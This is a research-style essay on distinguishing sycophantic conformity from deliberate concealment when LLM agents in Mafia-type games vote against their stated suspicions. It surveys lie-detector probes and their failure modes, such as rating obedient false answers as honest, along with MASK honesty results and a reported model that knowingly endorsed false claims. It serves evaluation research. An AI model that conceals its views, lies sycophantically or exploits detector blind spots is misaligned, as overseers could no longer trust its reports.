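Suppose the J-lens shows a strong trace of the case against Casey in a villager that votes for Alex. Like a private answer of "Casey", the trace would be some evidence that the villager has not changed its belief, but it would not rule out any of the other four explanations. For example, an agent that goes along only to avoid disapproval would also have the trace, because it still suspects Casey.

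A concealing agent may leave only a weak trace of its suspicion. If its notes already contain the line "vote with the majority until the final round", it can, like the instructed agents, carry out the plan without working out again whom it suspects. A conforming agent that is still deciding between Casey and the majority's choice might show a much stronger trace. A researcher who took a weak trace as evidence of persuasion would then classify the concealing agent's vote as more sincere than the conforming agent's.

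Ni and Zou's agents had no secret role and nothing to gain by hiding their views, so their experiment did not test for concealment. Identifying concealment would require a signal of why an agent voted as it did. Bito and colleagues came closest to this by comparing directions for normative and informational conformity, but their comparison may reflect differences between the prompts rather than between motives.

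### Do sycophancy and lying share a representation?

If going along with others resembled lying in a model's activations, an ordinary lie detector might catch it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They fitted classifiers to true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A classifier fitted to any one type worked well on the others.

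To elicit sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from an invented expert who favoured a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, and they counted each switch as a lie. They paired these lies with cases in which the expert endorsed the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the expert in both.

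Classifiers fitted to the five other types scored about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. A classifier fitted to all the datasets did well on all of them, including sycophancy. The activations therefore contain a usable signal, but a detector fitted without sycophantic examples is likely to miss it.

The gap was smaller in base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Classifiers fitted to four of the types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8B model, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training moves sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But models can conform without being trained to please people. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models gave in at least as often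 as their chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Some of the switches may not have been lies. A model that is unsure of its answer could reasonably defer to a professor, and Llama did switch more often when it was less confident. A lie detector shouldn't flag a sincere change of mind. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 50%. They got similar results when they kept only cases where the original answer was correct. Neither filter rules out persuasion, since a good argument from authority can change the mind of a model that is 60% confident.

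Sycophancy may not be a single thing either. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two forms. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view. They fitted a classifier to each form and tested it on both:

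| Classifier fitted to | Tested on | AUROC in Gemma 3 12B | AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy look similar in Gemma's activations and rather different in Llama's. Steering results were consistent with this. In Gemma, a direction built from one form changed the other about as effectively as the other's own direction did. In Llama, the factual direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction.

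It is unclear which form of sycophancy a vote in Mafia would resemble. Casey's guilt is a fact, but the villager cannot look it up and has to rely on judgement. A detector that works on one form of sycophancy in Llama might therefore fail on votes even if the villager is being sycophantic.

The classifiers also read the activations after the model had finished its reply, when the agreement was already in the text. They may therefore detect any agreement, including that of a Mafia agent that joins the majority because it has been convinced. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. Under a neutral prompt, steering with it also reduced the model's agreement with correct facts by 30%.

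*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism. In twelve open-weight models, many of the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were important both for judging isolated false statements and for responding to a user's false belief. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed the model's accuracy at judging facts. Classifiers fitted to sycophancy scored 0.83 to 0.85 on factual falsehoods in three models, but 0.61 in a fourth, smaller one.

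This conflicts with Ying and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies read the activations at different times. Pandey read them at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, while Ying and colleagues read them during the model's answer. Pandey's signal may therefore mean "the user's claim is wrong", and a model could detect that error without representing its own agreement as a lie. Pandey also found that, on matters of opinion, the overlapping heads wrote their information in an unrelated direction, which is another reason not to assume that the result extends to suspicions.

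### Lie detectors and bandwagon votes

A more basic difficulty is that a vote for Alex is not a statement that Alex is guilty. Lie detectors look for statements that the model believes are false, which *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls knowing falsehoods. Researchers might reasonably apply a detector when the villager says "I'm sure it's Alex". If the villager votes without speaking, there may be no falsehood to find, whatever its motive.

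Secret roles add another source of error. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers from earlier research on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many failed when true and false answers appeared under the same character prompt, partly because they tracked obedience. In a test where the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, all but one of the earlier classifiers scored below 0.5 in Llama 3.3 70B, and most scored below 0.2. They consistently rated the obedient false answer as more honest.

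In Mafia, a detector of this kind could make errors in both directions. A Mafia member prompted to deceive is obeying when it lies, so the detector might rate its lies as honest. A villager prompted to vote for its own top suspect is disobeying when it gives in to the crowd, so the detector might flag it.

Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a new classifier to examples in which obeying meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the character test and 1.00 on the obedience test. But their definition of a lie compares a character's statement with the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. As an ordinary assistant, the model has no answer to whether Casey is in the Mafia, so the definition gives no correct label for a suspicion that exists only within the game.

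Even a perfect detector of false statements would not show why an agent made them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish deception that depends on what the deceiver expects others to believe from a conditioned response. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. An agent that says "I suspect Alex too" whenever a majority forms could have learned a similar habit. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can tell the difference only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes, and that they need examples labelled this way before they can evaluate a detector.

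### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares conforming and concealing agents that have cast the same vote and stated the same suspicion. The closest work may be a 2025 study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, which *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports detected deception from activations in the hidden-role game Among Us. Detecting deception would not by itself distinguish an agent that hides its suspicion from one that yields to disapproval.

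An experiment could start from saved Mafia positions in which an open-weight model privately names Casey as its suspect and then votes for Alex. Researchers would replay each position many times in the four versions described earlier, with a public or secret ballot and with or without later rounds, keeping the stakes constant. They would classify an agent as conforming if it switches to Casey only when the ballot is secret, and as concealing if it also switches in a public final vote.

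The researchers would then fit a classifier using activations only from the public votes with more rounds to come, with labels taken from the other three versions. In these public votes, both groups name the same suspect, cast the same vote and read the same description of the ballot, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting the words "secret" or "final". The researchers would test the classifier on new games to check that it had not merely memorised positions.

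The two groups would also need the same mix of roles and similar confidence in Casey's guilt. If most of the concealing agents were detectives and most of the conforming ones were ordinary villagers, the classifier could be detecting role instead of concealment. Agents the coordinator had instructed to vote for Alex should form a third group, since Ni and Zou's results suggest they could easily be mistaken for members of the other two.

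Researchers could also train one copy of a model to avoid disapproval and another to protect its role. In a similar experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them had, and their classifier separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Training the motives in would make the labels more certain, but it might also create a difference between the copies that ordinary agents do not have.

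The main obstacle to using ordinary agents is the number of games required. Karpov and colleagues found 28 mismatches in 30 games. At that rate, collecting 1,000 mismatches would take about 1,070 games, not counting replays, and many of them would be noise or coordination.

If a classifier separated the groups, steering could test whether the signal it found affects votes. If it does, removing the signal should make concealing agents vote for Casey but leave conforming agents' votes unchanged. If the classifier failed to separate the groups, the result would be harder to interpret, because an agent may settle on its motive while writing its notes, and little trace of that motive may remain in its activations when it votes.

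## How a wrong label changes an honesty assessment

Nobody has run that experiment, so evaluators have to judge an agent's honesty from votes whose motives they often cannot establish. Counting every mismatch between vote and stated suspicion as deception can badly distort a model's record, and so can excusing every vote that went with the majority. The two methods can also produce different answers about which of two models is more honest.

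### What counts as a lie

Take the villager that gives Casey a 60% chance of being Mafia and Alex 30%. If it says "Casey is Mafia" and Casey is innocent, the statement is false but sincere. If it says "Alex is my top suspect", it says something it believes is false. It could also mislead the others with a true statement, such as "Four people suspect Alex, so I'm voting for Alex", which lets listeners assume it agrees with them.

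A silent vote for Alex is not a claim unless the rules make it one, for example by telling each player to vote for whoever it thinks is most likely guilty. Some versions of the game also make players explain their votes, and the explanation can be a lie even if the vote is not a claim.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say a reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not the statement is actually true. For example, a villager who is convinced of Alex's innocence but says "Alex is Mafia" has stated a knowing falsehood even if Alex is guilty. The definition doesn't mention intention. It excludes misleading truths, as well as lies that the model only plans in its reasoning, because the reasoning counts as context and not as part of the reply.

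To apply the definition, researchers need to know what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence of belief | What it requires | Use in Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model has read clearly establishes the fact | Works for a detective that has read the result of its inspection, or a Mafia member whose prompt names its teammates |
| Neutral elicitation | The model denies the fact under pressure but states it with high probability once researchers remove only the pressure | Needed for an ordinary villager's suspicion |
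| Training | The model could do well in training only by learning the fact | Works for general knowledge, but not for who is guilty in a new game |

It is hard to elicit a villager's belief neutrally here because the four accusations against Alex are both pressure and evidence. If researchers deleted them, a villager that the accusers had persuaded would go back to naming Casey, and its honest change of mind would look like a lie. A private probe is better because it keeps the accusations and removes the audience.

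Suspicion also comes in degrees. At 30% suspicion, "Alex is my top suspect" is false, "I have some suspicion of Alex" is true, and "I suspect Alex" could be either.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe" it. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

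The model first answers in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second model converts every answer to a definite value, and a program makes two comparisons:

- Honesty compares the statement under pressure with the belief.
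- Accuracy compares the belief with the truth.

A villager that sincerely accuses an innocent player would be honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Requiring consistent answers would also be useful in Mafia, because it would keep some random variation from being counted as deception. An agent that names Casey in 92% of repeated calls gives the same answer three times in a row only about 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, the MASK procedure would record no belief, so the agent's vote could not count as a lie.

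The rest of the method is harder to transfer. Ren and colleagues build intention into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer, for example by asking for a press statement that someone could use to deceive the public. They also leave out obvious role-play and any prompt with new evidence that might change the model's belief, whereas a game of Mafia consists largely of both.

### Where MASK stands now

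The top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is now 96.28 out of 100. However, the score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it includes the 25% to 35% of responses that are evasive or come from models with no clear belief. The top model lies in 3.7% of all its responses, but in 5.0% to 5.7% of those where it has a belief and gives a definite answer.

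Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's card. When a system prompt called for a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, Mythos 5.1 recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but went along with it, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

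*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication with seven newer models, reports that most still fit the old pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two were much more honest than it predicts. But results from different developers may not be comparable. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 uses a variant called MASK-Rectified, and the company corrected its MASK result five days after publishing the card.

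### Deceptive roles and deceptive statements

In Werewolf, even a werewolf makes true remarks about who voted for whom, and it may sincerely think that a villager is behaving oddly. An evaluator who treated everything a werewolf says as deceptive would mislabel such statements.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) labels each statement separately in a game played by eight agents. After every public statement, including the explanation of a vote, the speaker privately records whether it was being deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection. The other players record whether they found the statement deceptive and how suspicious it seemed.

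| Role | Statements | Deceptive according to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 (71%) |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 (76%) |
| Seer | 61 | 45 (74%) |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 (69%) |

The werewolves called 18 of their 74 statements honest. An evaluator who judged honesty by role alone would disagree with the speakers about 197 of the 324 statements (61%), mostly because players in other roles often called their own statements deceptive.

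It is unlikely that villagers lied almost as often as werewolves. Their prompts told them to be transparent, and Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. A villager that keeps a weak suspicion to itself hasn't said anything false, so WOLF's label covers far more than deliberate lies.

The other players' judgements agreed with the speakers' only 52% of the time. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed in 71% to 73% of cases. Players who picked statements at random would have done nearly as well, because speakers called about 70% of all statements deceptive.

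The paper's figures also conflict. It reports 7,320 statements from 100 games, but the figures by role cover 324 statements. It puts the werewolves' deception rate at 31%, but the table gives 76%. WOLF is therefore more useful as an example of how to label statements than as a measure of how often models deceive.

A werewolf that votes against its own interest is not necessarily trying to deceive. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to the game. If the other players vote the Jester out, it wins and the werewolves lose. Although their prompts warned them about this, werewolves running on GPT-4.1 voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. They probably mistook the Jester for a villager, since a model that read the finished transcripts identified the Jester only 25% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator might instead think the werewolves were joining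 the crowd to look innocent.

### What the two shortcuts do to the numbers

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 votes from each of two models, and we know the motive behind every mismatch. To keep the example simple, none of the mismatches come from tactical coordination, and for now only concealment counts as deception.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 70 | 20 |
| Conformity | 50 | 10 |
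| Concealment, voting with the majority | 15 | 10 |
| Concealment, voting against the majority | 5 | 20 |
| **All mismatches** | **140** | **60** |
| True rate of deception | 2% | 3% |
| Rate if every mismatch counts as deception | 14% | 6% |
| Rate after excusing majority votes and removing all errors | 0.5% | 2% |

Counting every mismatch as deception makes Model A look seven times as deceptive as it is, and more than twice as deceptive as Model B. Excusing votes with the majority makes Model B look four times as deceptive as Model A. Model B is the more deceptive of the two, but the second method ranks the models correctly only because Model B usually conceals by voting against the majority. Under that method, a third model that concealed 40 times, always by voting with the majority, would score 0%.

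The shortcuts are also unreliable for judging a single contested vote. If we know only that Model A voted against its stated suspicion, the chance that it was concealing something is 20 in 140, so calling such votes deceptive would be wrong six times out of seven.

An evaluator who excuses every vote cast with the majority can be right about most of those votes and still miss most of the concealment. Suppose 30 of Model A's errors also went with the majority, as did all 50 conforming votes. The evaluator then excuses 95 votes and is right about 80 of them (84%), but the other 15 are three-quarters of the cases of concealment.

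The 0.5% rate also depends on the evaluator recognising every error. If the other 40 errors stayed in the count, the rate would be 4.5%, and 40 of the 45 counted votes would be mistakes.

### The wrong remedy

A developer who accepts the 14% figure may treat Model A as a schemer, restrict what it can do and train it against deception. These measures would not address its 50 conforming votes, which have more to do with how it responds to a group. Collecting votes before the discussion or keeping the model's earlier answers in view might help more, since Ni and Zou found that three of their four models conformed less when they could see their own answer.

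Training a model to avoid mismatches between its stated suspicions and its votes could make it less honest. A villager that suspects Casey but votes for Alex can remove the mismatch by voting for Casey or by announcing that it suspects Alex. The second option improves its score even though the villager is lying about whom it suspects.

The opposite mistake is to treat a model that conceals its view as merely agreeable. Its developer might then reward it for disagreeing with the majority, but the model already has an independent view and hides it for a reason. It may learn to dissent when dissent is rewarded and keep hiding its view when that seems useful. The developer would do better to look for the reason, such as an instruction to survive at all costs, and check whether the model stops hiding its view after removing it.

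Scores like these can also affect whether a company releases a model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model mainly for coding. If the limit in the invented example were 5%, both models would fail if every mismatch counted but pass on their true rates.

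### Is it dishonest to hide a disagreement?

So far, conformity has not counted as deception. If it did, Model A's true rate would be 7% and Model B's 4%. Their order would reverse even if every motive were labelled correctly, so the choice of definition matters as much as the labelling.

One argument for counting herding as dishonesty is that it also misleads listeners. If the villager says "I think it's Alex" because it fears disapproval, the others will treat its agreement as further evidence, just as they would if it were hiding from the Mafia. Mittal's list of deception types includes sycophancy, defined as agreeing "to blend in or gain trust" without believing the claim. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic takes a similar view of models that say one thing when asked neutrally, then say the opposite under pressure and stand by it when challenged. It argues that something has gone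 wrong whether we call this lying or inconsistency.

The argument against is that lying requires an intention to make someone believe a falsehood, and a conforming agent may have no such aim. It may simply have learned to produce agreement. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a way to criticise such behaviour without calling it a lie. They call a reply sycophantic if it meets three conditions:

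1. The user expresses a belief or preference.
2. The model moves towards it.
3. The move makes the reply less sound, for example because the model drops a correction it should have made.

A model that changes its mind because of good evidence meets only the first two conditions. If we treat the accusers as the user, the same is true of a villager they have persuaded with good reasons, but a villager that hides its case against Casey meets all three.

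Conformity and dishonesty can overlap, because a person who conforms to avoid disapproval often wants to create a false impression. Asch's subjects who went along so as not to appear peculiar needed the group to think they saw the lines the same way. A villager could conform honestly by saying, "I still think it's Casey, but I'll go along with you."

The villager's statements are therefore a better guide to its honesty than the label "conformity". If it says it suspects Alex most while knowing that it suspects Casey more, it has lied, whatever its reason. A silent vote is not a lie, though it may mislead the others. Mittal's category would record this much but could not show whether the villager was conforming or concealing, since both can involve agreeing to blend in.

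### Deception that the rules allow

A werewolf that admitted its role would ruin the game. Everyone who plays knows that some players will lie, and the werewolf's prompt tells it to mislead the others. On this view, its lies are no more dishonest than a bluff in poker, and a benchmark that penalised those lies would reward bad play. Ren and colleagues leave out obvious role-play partly because it may not produce genuine deceit.

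The players being deceived in Mafia have accepted the rules, but a model that lies well in the game has shown that it can lie, and it might decide for itself that other situations are also harmless. Mythos 5.1 went along with false claims that it judged to be low-harm. A system prompt asked for those claims, but someone who later read an article about a faked moon landing would not have agreed to be misled.

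This suggests recording licensed deception separately, because it should not lower a model's honesty score but is still evidence of what the model can do. The licence covers what a werewolf tells the other players, but not a false answer to a researcher who asks about its role outside the game, unless the prompt allows that too. The rules also allow a detective to hide its role, but not a villager whose prompt tells it to be transparent.

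Suppose Mafia members and detectives cast 14 of Model A's 20 concealing votes, and villagers told to be open cast the other six. The rate of unlicensed concealment is then 0.6%, while the rate of all concealment is 2%. An evaluator could truthfully report either figure, so the report needs to specify which kind of concealment it counts.

### Reporting what remains unresolved

A real evaluator would not know all of Model A's motives. Suppose the evaluator uses replays and private probes to attribute 60 mismatches to error, 25 to conformity and 10 to concealment, but cannot explain the other 45. Concealment then accounts for at least 10 votes and at most 55, so the evaluator should report a range of 1.0% to 5.5%.

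Partial evidence can narrow the range. If Model A votes the same way in 20 of the unexplained cases when no later rounds follow, concealment for the sake of later rounds is an unlikely cause. The evaluator may still be unable to tell whether those votes were errors or conformity, but can lower the upper limit for concealment to 35 votes:

| | Lowest | Highest | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 6.0% | 10.5% | 7% |
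| Conformity | 2.5% | 7.0% | 5% |
| Concealment | 1.0% | 3.5% | 2% |

The middle of a range may not be the best estimate, because agents that conceal may be harder to classify than agents that make mistakes. If so, the true figure for concealment would be nearer the top. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about motives. To predict future games, an evaluator must also account for chance and for the dependence between votes from the same game.

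If the evaluator had found 25 cases of concealment in Model B and left 10 mismatches unexplained, Model B's concealment rate would be between 2.5% and 3.5%. This range overlaps with Model A's, so the evaluator could not tell which model conceals more often.

MASK has a similar problem with evasive answers and missing beliefs. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators defended counting evasions as non-lies because a model that always evades never states a falsehood. The creator considered it equally valid to leave out cases with no clear belief, but worried that this would mean comparing models on different examples. Publishing the shares of lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs separately would let readers calculate either score.

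A test with known error rates would allow a single estimate instead of a range. Suppose that a test flags a share *s* of concealing votes and a share *f* of other mismatches. If it flags *F* out of *M* mismatches, the estimated number of concealing votes is

(*F* − *f* × *M*) / (*s* − *f*)

If *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, the test would flag about 16 of Model A's concealing votes and 12 of its other mismatches, or 28 in all. The formula gives (28 − 14) / 0.7 = 20, the correct number of concealing votes. The result would not identify which votes those were, since 12 of the 28 flagged votes are false alarms. Researchers would also have to measure *s* and *f* beforehand, on votes whose motives they already know.
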